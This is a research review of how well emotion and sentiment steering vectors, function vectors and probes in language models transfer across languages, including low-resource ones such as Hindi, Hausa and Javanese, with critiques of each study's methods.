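| Model | English | Other languages | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% → 83% | 8% → 84% | 7% → 67% |
| OLMo 2 | 11% → 91% | 11% → 86% | 11% → 66% |
| Ministral 8B | 10% → 91% | 11% → 79% | 11% → 46% |

The starting rates are low because a model has only one top answer for each text, which limits its average rate across nine target emotions to 1/9, or about 11%.

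Most of the gap between English and the other languages is due to Hindi. Without Hindi, the other languages average between 87% and 91% in all three models. Genre also matters, since steering Llama worked no better on English Reddit comments than on Hindi stories (67% for both).

It is unclear whether any of this is transfer between languages, because Reichman and colleagues do not state which language or languages they used to train the module. The 40 directions come from English rewrites, so the module always works in a subspace found in English. Its success on Italian comments would be strong evidence of transfer if they trained it only on English, but if they also used Italian comments, it would show only that a network can learn to change their labels.

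Training and testing also use the same output, which is a problem because a module could ignore the text, always make "sad" the most likely answer, and score 100% in every language. The penalty on the final hidden state limits how much else the module can change, but it cannot rule this out, because the answer depends on that state. A better test would ask the steered model a question that depends on the emotion but doesn't name it, such as whether the writer would want the event to happen again.

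The results also depend on the settings. For fear in Hindi stories, the success rate was 33% with 40 directions, 6% with 25, 81% with 20 and 100% with only two. It also reached 100% with 40 directions when the researchers doubled the required difference in log probability to 20. The weak Hindi results may therefore reflect how the researchers trained the module more than how the models represent emotion in Hindi.

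Removing the network's nonlinear step lowered success from 99.7% to 26% for sadness in French, from 43% to 11% for anger in English tweets, and from 33% to 1% for fear in Hindi. Without that step, the network could still have learned to add a fixed vector, so the drop is a reason to doubt that a single direction per emotion explains the original success rates. Poor training could also have caused the drop.

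Reichman and colleagues did not measure expressed emotion, but they give three examples of texts that the steered model rewrote, two in English and one in French. With fear as the target, the model changed "Je savais que je prenais des risques" (I knew I was taking risks) to "Je crains que je prenais des risques" (I fear that I was taking risks). The new sentence mentions fear but omits that the speaker knew about the risks, and its second verb is in the wrong form.

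### A vector for the labelling task

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more clearly, using a separate vector for each language. These are function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and represents a task that the model has inferred from examples.

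To find the relevant heads, the researchers gave the model examples of a simple task in which the answer is a word from the prompt, then shuffled the answers so they no longer matched their prompts. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact examples and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effect in Qwen3-8B and the top five in Llama 3.1 8B.

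Next, they wrote prompts with five texts and their emotion labels, followed by a text without a label. For each language, they averaged each selected head's output at the last token of these prompts and added up the averages:

v(language) = sum of the selected heads' average outputs

Finally, they added this vector to the hidden states while the model labelled new texts without any examples. Adding it in several layers worked much better than adding it in one or two.

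The table shows the macro-F1 scores of Qwen3-8B in five languages. The columns are the languages of the texts.

| Vector from | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| German | 50.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Spanish | 54.4 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
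| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

The vector's source language made little difference. A vector from the same language as the text raised the score by 22.2 points on average, and one from another language raised it by 21.2. For Chinese texts, the English vector worked slightly better than the Chinese one.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the instructions and listed colours and nations in the prompt alongside the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen's scores fell to between 0 and 8. For example, the model answered "yellow" for the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No,'" but changed its answer to "fear" when given a function vector. The score for Chinese texts rose from 0 to 41.4 with the English vector and to 42.2 with the Chinese one.

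These results do not support an English-centred account of the task. In the Llama tests with colours and nations, the English vector had the lowest average score of the five vectors in every language, including English, and the Russian vector had the highest. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but the ranking contrasts with the results of Schut and colleagues, whose English topic vectors generally worked best.

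### Shared task or shared emotion

Xue and colleagues conclude that function vectors capture task-relevant information that does not depend on the language. This is a reasonable conclusion about the task, but it does not establish that a model uses the same representation of joy or fear across languages.

The main reason is that the vector is an average over prompts with different answers. If the decomposition from the first section applies to the outputs of attention heads and all emotions are equally common, averaging over emotions gives

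average over emotions of h(language, emotion) = m + u(language)

The shared emotion term b and the language-specific term g each sum to zero over emotions, so both cancel. Real datasets contain more of some emotions than others, which would leave a small remainder. But the model receives the same vector with a joyful text as with a fearful one, so the difference between its answers must come from how it processes the texts.

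The answer format may explain much of the transfer. In the prompt templates that Xue and colleagues give, the instructions and labels are in English even when the text is in German. They took every vector from the last token of the prompt, just before an English label, so part of what the vectors have in common could be an instruction to give a short English answer from a list of emotions. Vectors from different languages had cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama, but a shared format would also make them similar. Using labels in each text's own language would show how much of the similarity depends on the English format.

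Format problems could also explain the low scores without a vector. In this setting, the researchers scored only the first token, so an answer that began with "The" got no credit even if it went on to name the right emotion. Qwen's German score rose from 16.9 to 64.1 when the prompt contained five labelled German examples, so the model could recognise emotions in German.

Xue and colleagues point out that the vectors helped even when the instructions already named the task and the possible labels. A vector could make later layers rely more on the emotional content of a text. If a Russian vector does this for German texts, those layers must be able to detect emotion in German much as they do in Russian, which would be some evidence that the two languages share emotion representations. But the vector could also help by correcting the format, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

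The errors suggest that a general preference for certain labels explains only part of the vectors' effect. When the researchers combined function vectors with labelled examples, the model recognised more joyful texts but also mislabelled more texts as joyful. It made fewer false predictions of fear, sadness and surprise. A vector that made some labels more likely and others less likely regardless of the text would have this kind of effect. But for anger and disgust, the model found more correct cases and made fewer false predictions, which is harder to explain this way.

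The language of the labelled examples mattered much more than the language of the vector. For German texts, Qwen scored 64.1 with German examples but only about 45 with English, Chinese or Russian ones. With a vector alone, it scored between 41 and 44 whatever the vector's language. German examples apparently provide information that the vectors lack, such as how the German annotators used the labels. Adding a vector to the examples raised the score in 21 of 25 language combinations, and the average gain across all 25 was 2.6 points.

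All five languages have a lot of text on the internet, so the study provides little evidence about languages with less, such as Hausa. Its source dataset covers 28 languages, so a broader test would be fairly easy.

### When reading and controlling diverge

A direction found in one language may be useful for steering a property in another language even if it is poor at detecting that property there. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) compared detection and steering for grammar in XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The data were sentence pairs from 17 languages. The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For each language, Rahbar trained a linear probe on the middle layer to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, then tested it on the other 16 languages.

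Transfer was worse between languages with more different syntax. Across the 272 combinations of source and target language, accuracy correlated at −0.66 with syntactic distance. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, the probes did no better than guessing even in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47, with an uncertainty interval from −0.77 to 0.18. Removing them also narrowed the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself, so the study cannot determine how much of the decline was due to bad probes.

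Rahbar tested steering by adding each probe's direction to the hidden states and measuring how much more probable the correct sentence became relative to the incorrect one. A language's own direction increased the difference in log probability by 6.21 more than a random direction of the same size. Directions from other languages increased it by an average of 2.85, which multiplies the odds of the correct sentence by about 17. Their effect was larger than that of the random directions in 223 of the 272 combinations.

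Unlike probe transfer, steering showed no reliable decline with distance (p = 0.155). Treating the 272 combinations as independent would have given p = 0.0006, but they are not independent because each language appears in 32 of them. With only 17 languages, the test could have missed a weak decline.

On average, even the directions from the four languages whose probes failed improved grammar in other languages, possibly because steering can work with a poor direction. If a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the right direction, it moves the model 30% as far along that direction as a perfect vector would, which may be enough to change the output. A probe with the same cosine could perform close to chance, because its score would mostly reflect unrelated differences between sentences. An offset between languages also harms a transferred probe without affecting an added vector, as in the two-dimensional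 example.

The same could be true of emotion. An English emotion vector might steer Bengali text even if an English emotion probe fails on Bengali, or if the English and Bengali emotion directions are far apart.

### Changing how a model writes

Apart from work on positive and negative sentiment, few studies have tested whether vectors for expressed emotion transfer between languages. The nearest substitute is figurative language, which, like emotion, depends on conventions that differ from one language to another. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2026) studies idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German.

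For each language and figure of speech, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of literal image captions from that of figurative examples. They scaled all the resulting vectors to the same length and added them to the hidden states of four models as the models continued new captions. A language model then judged whether the continuations contained the intended figure of speech. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs.

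Vectors from other languages raised the average share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech. Increases were statistically significant in 233 combinations and decreases in six. The share rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. In one example, a Spanish idiom vector led Llama to write in English that a boy "grinned from ear to ear", rather than insert a Spanish expression.

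The researchers also split each language's vector into a shared and a language-specific part. The shared part is the average of the other languages' vectors. The language-specific part, or residual, is what remains of the language's own vector after removing its component along that average. The two parts correspond roughly to b and g in the decomposition. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's outputs with the intended figure of speech.

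| Language | No vector | Own vector | Average of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

In English, Spanish and German, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the language's own vector, perhaps partly because averaging cancels some of the noise in individual vectors. In Chinese and Italian, the residual was still fairly effective, so these languages' vectors contained something useful that the others lacked. The researchers scaled the residual up to full length, so its effect is larger than its contribution to the original vector.

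These vectors probably represent more than figures of speech. The image captions used as literal examples also differ from the figurative examples in genre and register. In English and Chinese, steering with the average of the vectors for the other figures of speech also increased the intended one, which suggests that part of the effect was a general move away from caption-like writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, the average gains remained positive.

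In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 percentage points, but vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6. The model may have recognised figurative Bengali well enough to provide a useful direction but been unable to write it. When explicitly asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one in only 20.8% of outputs, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. Vectors from other languages also worked better on Bengali in Ministral, with gains of 4.4 to 8.7 points. A failure to steer emotion in a language could likewise come from the model's weak writing in that language, even if its emotion directions align with those of other languages.

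Some of the evidence for transfer between languages comes from studies of reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) as an example of successful transfer. The paper uses machine translations of English syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, to test steering in nine other languages. Machine translation suits this test because a valid syllogism is valid in every language, but translation does not preserve emotion as reliably.

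### Side effects in other languages

Steering can produce the intended effect and still damage the text. In the figurative language study, vectors increased the share of outputs that were both figurative and reasonably coherent, but average coherence fell. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 23 methods of controlling two Gemma models. They targeted general concepts rather than emotions, and compared English prompts with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

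A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the prompt and its fluency. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with English before the slash and the average of the other languages after it.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
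| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

Steering with difference of means, the simple subtraction from the first section, expressed the concept as well in other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much in those languages. Fluency held up much better with A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token. FLAS, which uses a neural network to calculate the intervention from a description of the concept, was less than half as effective in other languages as in English.

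Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in other languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. An emotion vector could therefore appear to transfer perfectly if researchers measured only how sad or happy the output was. These losses may be greater in long outputs. Xue and colleagues, whose models only had to produce labels, warn that steering throughout a longer text could disrupt the model's hidden states and make the writing worse.

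Prompting lost almost none of its effect in the other languages and had fewer side effects than any of the steering methods in the table. Asking a model for a sad story in Korean is likely to work better than adding an English vector.

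## Why decoding and steering weaken in low-resource languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from languages with a lot of text on the internet. In languages with less text, models tend to recognise emotion less reliably, and steering has less effect. The model may represent emotion along a different direction in these languages, but it may also understand them poorly, split their words into too many tokens, or be unable to write them fluently. A steering vector can also have the right direction but the wrong size.

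### Emotion recognition in 32 languages

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with more than 700 participants. Participants' systems had to name the emotions that most readers would attribute to the writer of a short text. One track covered 28 languages, and teams could train on labelled texts in the test language. Another covered 32 languages, but teams could use labelled texts only from other languages. The table shows the best macro-F1 scores for some of the languages. Emakhuwa is a language of Mozambique, and Javanese and Sundanese are languages of Indonesia.

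| Language | With labelled texts in the language | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Hausa | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| German | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| Chinese | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.657 | 0.508 |
| Sundanese | 0.550 | 0.467 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Javanese | – | 0.439 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 0.210 |

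Across the 28 languages in both tracks, the best score without labelled texts in the target language was on average only 4 points lower than the best score with them. The loss exceeded 10 points in four languages, all African: Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Emakhuwa and Yoruba. The most successful team in the second track fine-tuned Gemma 2 separately for each target language on texts in the other languages. Knowledge about emotion therefore transfers well between many languages, but fine-tuning changes a model, so these scores are not evidence that the original model used the same emotion directions across languages.

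Training on a closely related language can help more than using a large model. For Javanese, the organisers' baseline was a small model fine-tuned on related languages. It scored 0.464, and no team beat it. Sundanese is the only related language in the collection with training texts, and it has just 924.

Resources explain only part of the ranking. Hausa ranked above German and Chinese, and Swahili did poorly despite having more labelled training texts than English. The texts also differ from language to language, as the recordings did in the speech study. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), which describes most of the data, explains that annotators made up the Hindi and Marathi sentences to express emotion on a given topic. Most of these sentences have a single label, which makes them easier to classify than a Yoruba headline or a tweet with mixed feelings.

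Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa avoid this problem because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. In the track without labelled texts in the target language, the same team scored highest in both languages, with 0.555 for Portuguese and 0.210 for Emakhuwa. Some of the difference could come from translations that no longer fit the original labels, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the language itself matters.

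The gap could still come from poor general language ability, since a model that processes a language poorly cannot reliably identify emotions in it. Muhammad and colleagues found that one multilingual model, mDeBERTa, performed poorly on Igbo, Emakhuwa and Yoruba, which are all missing from its pretraining data. They also found that large language models handled low-resource languages significantly better when the instructions were in English, so some of the errors probably come from poor processing of the instructions.

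In more recent work on this data, Xue and colleagues tested only five languages, all well-resourced, and even there the scores varied widely, probably in part because of the answer format. A low score in Yoruba therefore does not prove that a model's hidden states lack information about emotion in that language.

### Hindi stories and old German plays

In experiments by Reichman and colleagues, steering modules raised the share of texts in which a model identified the target emotion by about 50 percentage points for Hindi stories and by more than 80 for the old German plays. The researchers think the models' training data covers both kinds of text poorly.

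Distortion does not explain why Hindi responded less. For Hindi, it was high in about three quarters of the layers of Ministral and of OLMo 2's instruct version, but it was also high in most of these models' layers for the German plays. By Stress-2, the other measure of layout, the Hindi stories fitted the emotion space better than the plays in all five models. Probes were also at least as accurate on Hindi as on the plays. In Llama's instruct version, for example, they correctly labelled 55% of the Hindi texts and 43% of the German ones.

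The weakness was also limited to certain emotions. In Ministral, steering Hindi texts towards anger raised the anger rate from 22% to 87%, but steering them towards happiness lowered the happiness rate from 14% to 10%. In Llama, sadness rose from 9% to 100%, but surprise rose only from 0% to 20%. The failures should be more uniform if the models represented all Hindi emotion poorly. Poor writing in Hindi cannot be the reason either, because the models only had to name an emotion. The modules are the most likely source of the problem, because the fear results showed that success in Hindi depends heavily on the training settings.

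### Steering with lists of words

Laurent and colleagues tested steering in languages with far fewer resources than Hindi. They used lists of positive and negative words, which are easier to obtain than labelled sentences. They took the words from a lexicon in which people rated valence from 0 to 1, putting words rated above 0.8 in the positive list and words rated below 0.2 in the negative one.

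The researchers averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens, then took the difference between the two lists' means as the steering vector. They made an English vector from English words and a multilingual vector from words pooled across 11 languages. The lists in other languages are automatic translations that keep the English ratings, which creates both cultural and technical problems.

To decide where to add the vector, they trained a linear probe in each layer to separate positive from negative words and ranked the layers by the probe's score. They then tried steering all layers, the best half, or the best five. Within each layer, they trained 100 small decision trees on the same task and steered only the neurons the trees used. Each tree uses at most seven neurons, so they steered at most 700 of the 2,560 in each Gemma 3 layer. Without this selection, Qwen and Llama often produced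 gibberish.

The models were the base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. In each language, the models continued 1,000 neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer", once with steering towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. An output counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and GlotLID, a language identifier, classified it as being in the same language as the prompt.

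The table shows success rates in percent for six of the languages, with the multilingual vector's rate before the slash and the English vector's after it.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 / 95.0 | 45.1 / 44.5 | 65.8 / 66.4 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 / 82.3 | 46.8 / 42.9 | 37.0 / 38.6 |
| Icelandic | 66.8 / 62.3 | 10.9 / 12.1 | 23.1 / 20.0 |
| Hausa | 58.9 / 54.6 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 9.6 / 9.3 |
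| Javanese | 37.9 / 37.8 | 9.8 / 10.2 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| Sundanese | 27.2 / 25.6 | 5.7 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 7.5 |

The lowest success rates may not reflect any steering. Suppose an unsteered model continues 10% of the Javanese sentences positively, 10% negatively and the rest neutrally. Half of the 2,000 trials target positive sentiment and half target negative, so this model would have a success rate of 10% without a steering vector.

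A check with 100 outputs per condition supports this concern for Qwen. In Javanese, steering succeeded 9% of the time with the selected neurons and 6% with random neurons in the same layers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Steering clearly worked for Gemma in Hausa, where it succeeded 56% of the time with the selected neurons and 16% with random ones. However, the two conditions were matched only for the number of neurons, not for the size of the steering vector, and the part of the vector that falls on random neurons can be much longer.

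### Right sentiment, wrong language

An output can fail by being in the wrong language or by having the wrong sentiment. The success rate combines the two, but the study also reports language separately, so they can be told apart. In the next table, the number before the slash is the percentage of outputs with the multilingual vector that were in the right language. The number after it is the percentage of those outputs that also had the right sentiment, which is the success rate divided by the language rate.

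| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 / 95 | 92 / 49 | 99 / 67 |
| Icelandic | 97 / 69 | 94 / 12 | 92 / 25 |
| Hausa | 90 / 65 | 61 / 3 | 76 / 13 |
| Javanese | 65 / 59 | 52 / 19 | 34 / 13 |
| Sundanese | 46 / 59 | 48 / 12 | 48 / 12 |

Gemma succeeded more than twice as often in Hausa as in Sundanese, mostly because it stayed in the right language more often. When it did, its sentiment was right 65% of the time in Hausa and 59% in Sundanese. If it had always stayed in Sundanese and kept that rate, success would have risen from 27% to 59%. The remaining gap to English, about 35 points, comes from wrong sentiment.

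With Llama, by contrast, only 13% of the Javanese outputs had the right sentiment, compared with 41% of the outputs in other languages. The vector evidently affected Llama's outputs, but mostly those in other languages.

Laurent and colleagues do not report how often the unsteered models stayed in the language of the prompt, so it is unclear whether steering caused them to switch languages. Some of the apparent switches may also be errors by the language identifier, because Javanese, Sundanese and Indonesian are related, and a short informal text in one could pass for another. The researchers checked the sentiment judge by hand but not the language identifier.

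### Linguistic collapse and the size of the vector

At high strengths, the steered text broke down. With the English vector at full strength, Llama continued a Javanese sentence about a text message by repeating "Not. I." over and over. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in vector size. In Gemma, the multilingual vector has a norm, or length, of about 5,000, while a vector from Javanese words alone has a norm of about 2,000. They conclude that Javanese occupies a compact region of the hidden-state space and that vectors from other languages push Javanese hidden states out of that region.

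For example, negative Javanese words might average −1,000 on a single axis and positive ones 1,000. Adding 5,000 to a neutral hidden state at 0 would put it five times as far from neutral as the average positive word. Later layers would then receive a hidden state that Javanese text had never produced.

These numbers are the norms of full vectors, and the 2,000 is the distance between positive and negative words, not the size of the hidden states. The researchers steered only the selected neurons, where Gemma's vectors had a norm of at most about 500. The usual strength of 0.75 reduces that to 375. The total shift can be larger because each layer passes its changes on to the next, and the best setting for Javanese steered 17 layers. Whether that is too much depends on how far Javanese hidden states normally vary along the same neurons, which the study does not measure.

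The mismatch also does not explain the differences between models. In Qwen, the longest vector, from Chinese, had a norm of about 1,150, while the Javanese vector had a norm of less than 200. In Llama, the corresponding norms were about 24 and less than 5. The imbalance in both models was therefore at least as great as the factor of 2.5 in Gemma.

Collapse cannot directly account for the main results, because Gemma collapsed at a steering strength of 1.0 and the researchers used 0.75. Collapse is also not unique to low-resource languages, since Llama produced gibberish even in English when the researchers steered every neuron in five layers at half strength. An oversized vector can ruin a text, but this does not establish that Javanese is especially prone to collapse.

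### High alignment and poor steering in Llama

The English direction appears to be right for Javanese, since the two languages' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.983 in Gemma, 0.968 in Llama and 0.912 in Qwen. In Llama, a step along the English direction should therefore have about 97% of its effect in Javanese, yet steering with the English vector succeeded in only 4.7% of Javanese trials. Laurent and colleagues suggest that Llama's small and nearly constant norms make it resistant to outside changes.

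A simpler explanation is that the cosines are mostly about something other than sentiment. Selecting neurons reduced the peak norm in Gemma from over 10,000 to about 500. Since squared lengths add up across neurons, the selected neurons contain only about

(500 / 10,000)² = 0.25%

of the vector's squared length. In Llama, where the norm fell from about 25 to less than 2.5, the figure is at most about 1%. If the cosines compare full vectors, they almost entirely reflect neurons that the decision trees did not need to tell positive words from negative ones. The vectors could be nearly parallel overall and still point in quite different directions on the neurons that the researchers steered.

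Word length could produce such a large shared component. In many language models, the first token of a text has enormous values in a few neurons, whatever the token is. Suppose one neuron has a value of 12,000 for the first token and 0 for all others. If each word's vector is an average over its tokens, including the first, a one-token word averages 12,000 and a two-token word averages 6,000. A slight tendency for negative words to be longer would then create a large "sentiment" vector that points the same way in every language. Three-token and four-token words differ by only 1,000, so languages whose words split into more tokens would have shorter vectors and look more compact.

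This is speculative, but it would fit the finding that the norm jumps in layer 1 of Llama and by layer 6 of Qwen, then barely changes until the last layers. An easy test would be to use positive and negative words with the same number of tokens. The near-perfect alignment is also hard to reconcile with Qwen3-4B's failure on stories in Japanese, Arabic and Russian.

### Direction, size, tokens or writing

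The weak results in Javanese have at least four possible explanations, which predict different outcomes in further experiments.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | A vector from Javanese words steers Javanese text much better than an English vector of the same size |
| Wrong size | A strength chosen for Javanese alone brings success close to the level in English |
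| Poor tokenisation | Steering also weakens in English when English words are split artificially into as many tokens as Javanese ones |
| Weak writing | The unsteered model already drifts out of Javanese, and steering works better when the answer is a single word |

Laurent and colleagues calculated the Javanese vector needed for the first experiment but used it only to study norms and cosines. They varied the steering strength in five languages, including Javanese, but for each model and vector type they chose a single strength for all languages.

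The existing data count against tokenisation as the main cause. Gemma uses an average of 15.1 tokens for a prompt in Icelandic, 13.7 for the same prompt in Hausa, 12.6 in Javanese and 12.5 in Sundanese, compared with 8.5 in English. Among the four non-English languages, steering worked better in those that required more tokens. However, token counts do not measure how meaningful the pieces are, so splitting could still do some harm.

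The best-supported explanation is that models write poorly in low-resource languages, at least in Gemma, where switching out of Sundanese accounts for nearly half of the gap between English and Sundanese. In the study of figurative language, Qwen3-8B similarly failed to write figurative Bengali, even though its Bengali vectors worked in other languages. But weak writing does not explain why Qwen wrote 61% of its outputs in Hausa and gave only 3% of them the right sentiment. A steering vector with the wrong direction or size, or a poor grasp of Hausa, could explain that result.

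### Whether multilingual vectors help

Laurent and colleagues conclude that pooling word lists from many languages works better than using English alone for mid- and low-resource languages. In the three low-resource languages, the multilingual vector did better in six of nine combinations of model and language, but most of the margins were tiny. With 2,000 outputs per condition, only two of the nine differences are as large as twice their standard error. The multilingual vector was 4.3 points better for Hausa in Gemma, and the English vector was 1.6 points better for Sundanese in Llama.

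The case is stronger for the four mid-resource languages (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque). On average, the multilingual vector was better by 2.5 points in Gemma and Qwen and by 1.4 in Llama. All three differences were statistically significant. For Chinese in Qwen, however, the multilingual vector was 5.4 points worse.

The researchers attribute part of the advantage to the pooled vector being shorter, particularly if the languages' directions differ. But with cosines this high, differences in direction would hardly shorten it. Averaging two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.98 reduces the length by only 0.5%. The pooled vector must be shorter mainly because it includes languages whose own vectors are short, and scaling down the English vector would have the same effect.

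A follow-up on Hausa in Gemma tested this by giving the English vector the multilingual vector's size, layers, neurons and strength. The English vector's success rate rose from 54.6% to 56.5%, closing 1.9 points of the 4.3-point gap. The multilingual vector was still significantly better at producing the right sentiment, but no longer significantly better at producing it in the right language. So even in pooling's best low-resource case, only a small advantage remains after accounting for size and placement.

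The steering strengths tested may have put the English vector at a disadvantage. Of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the lowest worked best for English in all three models, so an even lower strength might have worked better.

They also chose the set of layers for each combination by its final success rate, which favours lucky results. If three settings were equally good, with a true success rate of 38%, the best of the three would come out about 0.9 points too high on average. This inflates the results for both vectors, so it should not consistently favour either, but it adds noise to a comparison in which many margins are below 2 points. Choosing the layers on separate prompts would solve the problem.

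The GPT-4.1 judge was less reliable in Javanese than in English, where it was right in 145 of 150 cases. A Javanese speaker agreed with 46 of its 50 negative verdicts but only 36 of its 50 positive ones, and rated seven of the other 14 texts negative. The speaker also found sentiment in 15 of 50 texts that the judge had called neutral, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 37.9%. The study did not check the judge's verdicts in Hausa or Sundanese. It also did not measure fluency in detail, and Yang and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors reduced fluency more in other languages than in English.

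Finally, the multilingual vector contains words from all 11 test languages. Its advantage in Hausa could come from a better general sentiment direction or from the Hausa words themselves, and testing a vector built without Hausa would show which. Laurent and colleagues consider the inclusion of test-language words a minor limitation because translating a word list into a new language is easy. But they did not test whether a vector made from the Hausa list alone would work better than the pooled one.

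## Human differences in emotion and the validity of the tests

A model that represented every emotion identically in all languages would do well on most tests for shared representations. It could still be wrong, because speakers of different languages do not all interpret, name and express emotions in the same way.

The same situation can evoke different emotions in different cultures. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. A model can handle this with one grief direction for all languages, as long as the lanterns activate it in Chinese text and not in English text. But when a word covers a different range of feelings than its usual translation, the hidden states for the two words should differ, so the language-specific term g in the decomposition should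 not be zero. In a correct model, g would match the differences between people.

### How languages group emotions

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, measured differences in word meaning across 2,474 languages from 20 families. They looked for colexification, where a language uses one word for two concepts. Persian *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while *dard*, in a dialect of the Caucasian language Dargwa, means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

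For each family, the researchers built a network of 24 emotion concepts, linked two concepts if languages in the family used one word for both, and divided the network into clusters. They then compared the families' clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two networks group the concepts identically and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Networks with few links can make agreement look too low, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only clusters that matched better than chance. The averages rose to 0.22 and 0.41, but emotions still varied more. Families that were closer together geographically agreed more, but the correlation with distance was only −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

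The language families shared a structure based on valence and activation, which corresponds to arousal. Jackson and colleagues had 200 online participants rate the concepts on six dimensions and tested which ratings best predicted the clusters. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of 19 families, and activation was the best in the other six. Dominance, certainty, sociality and the tendency to approach or avoid something were much weaker predictors.

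The analysis used the same 200 people's ratings for every language family. The result therefore shows that languages seldom group emotions these raters found pleasant with ones they found unpleasant, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. It does not show that speakers of all languages find each emotion equally pleasant. A shared word also does not prove that speakers cannot tell two feelings apart.

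### Early evidence of English norms

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, tested whether models preserve such differences. They compared XLM-R with four monolingual models, one each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. From each model, they took vectors for phrases such as "I feel joy", covering 271 emotions.

Because vectors from different models are not directly comparable, the researchers compared the distances between emotions within each model or language. For each emotion, they listed its distances to the other emotions and correlated this list with the corresponding list from another model or language. The correlation is high if, for example, joy is close to elation and far from anger in both. The table shows the average correlations.

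| Language | Compared with English, separate models | Compared with English, both in XLM-R | Single-language model compared with XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

XLM-R brought the other languages closer to English and changed their emotion spaces more than it changed the English one. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors emotions in other languages to English.

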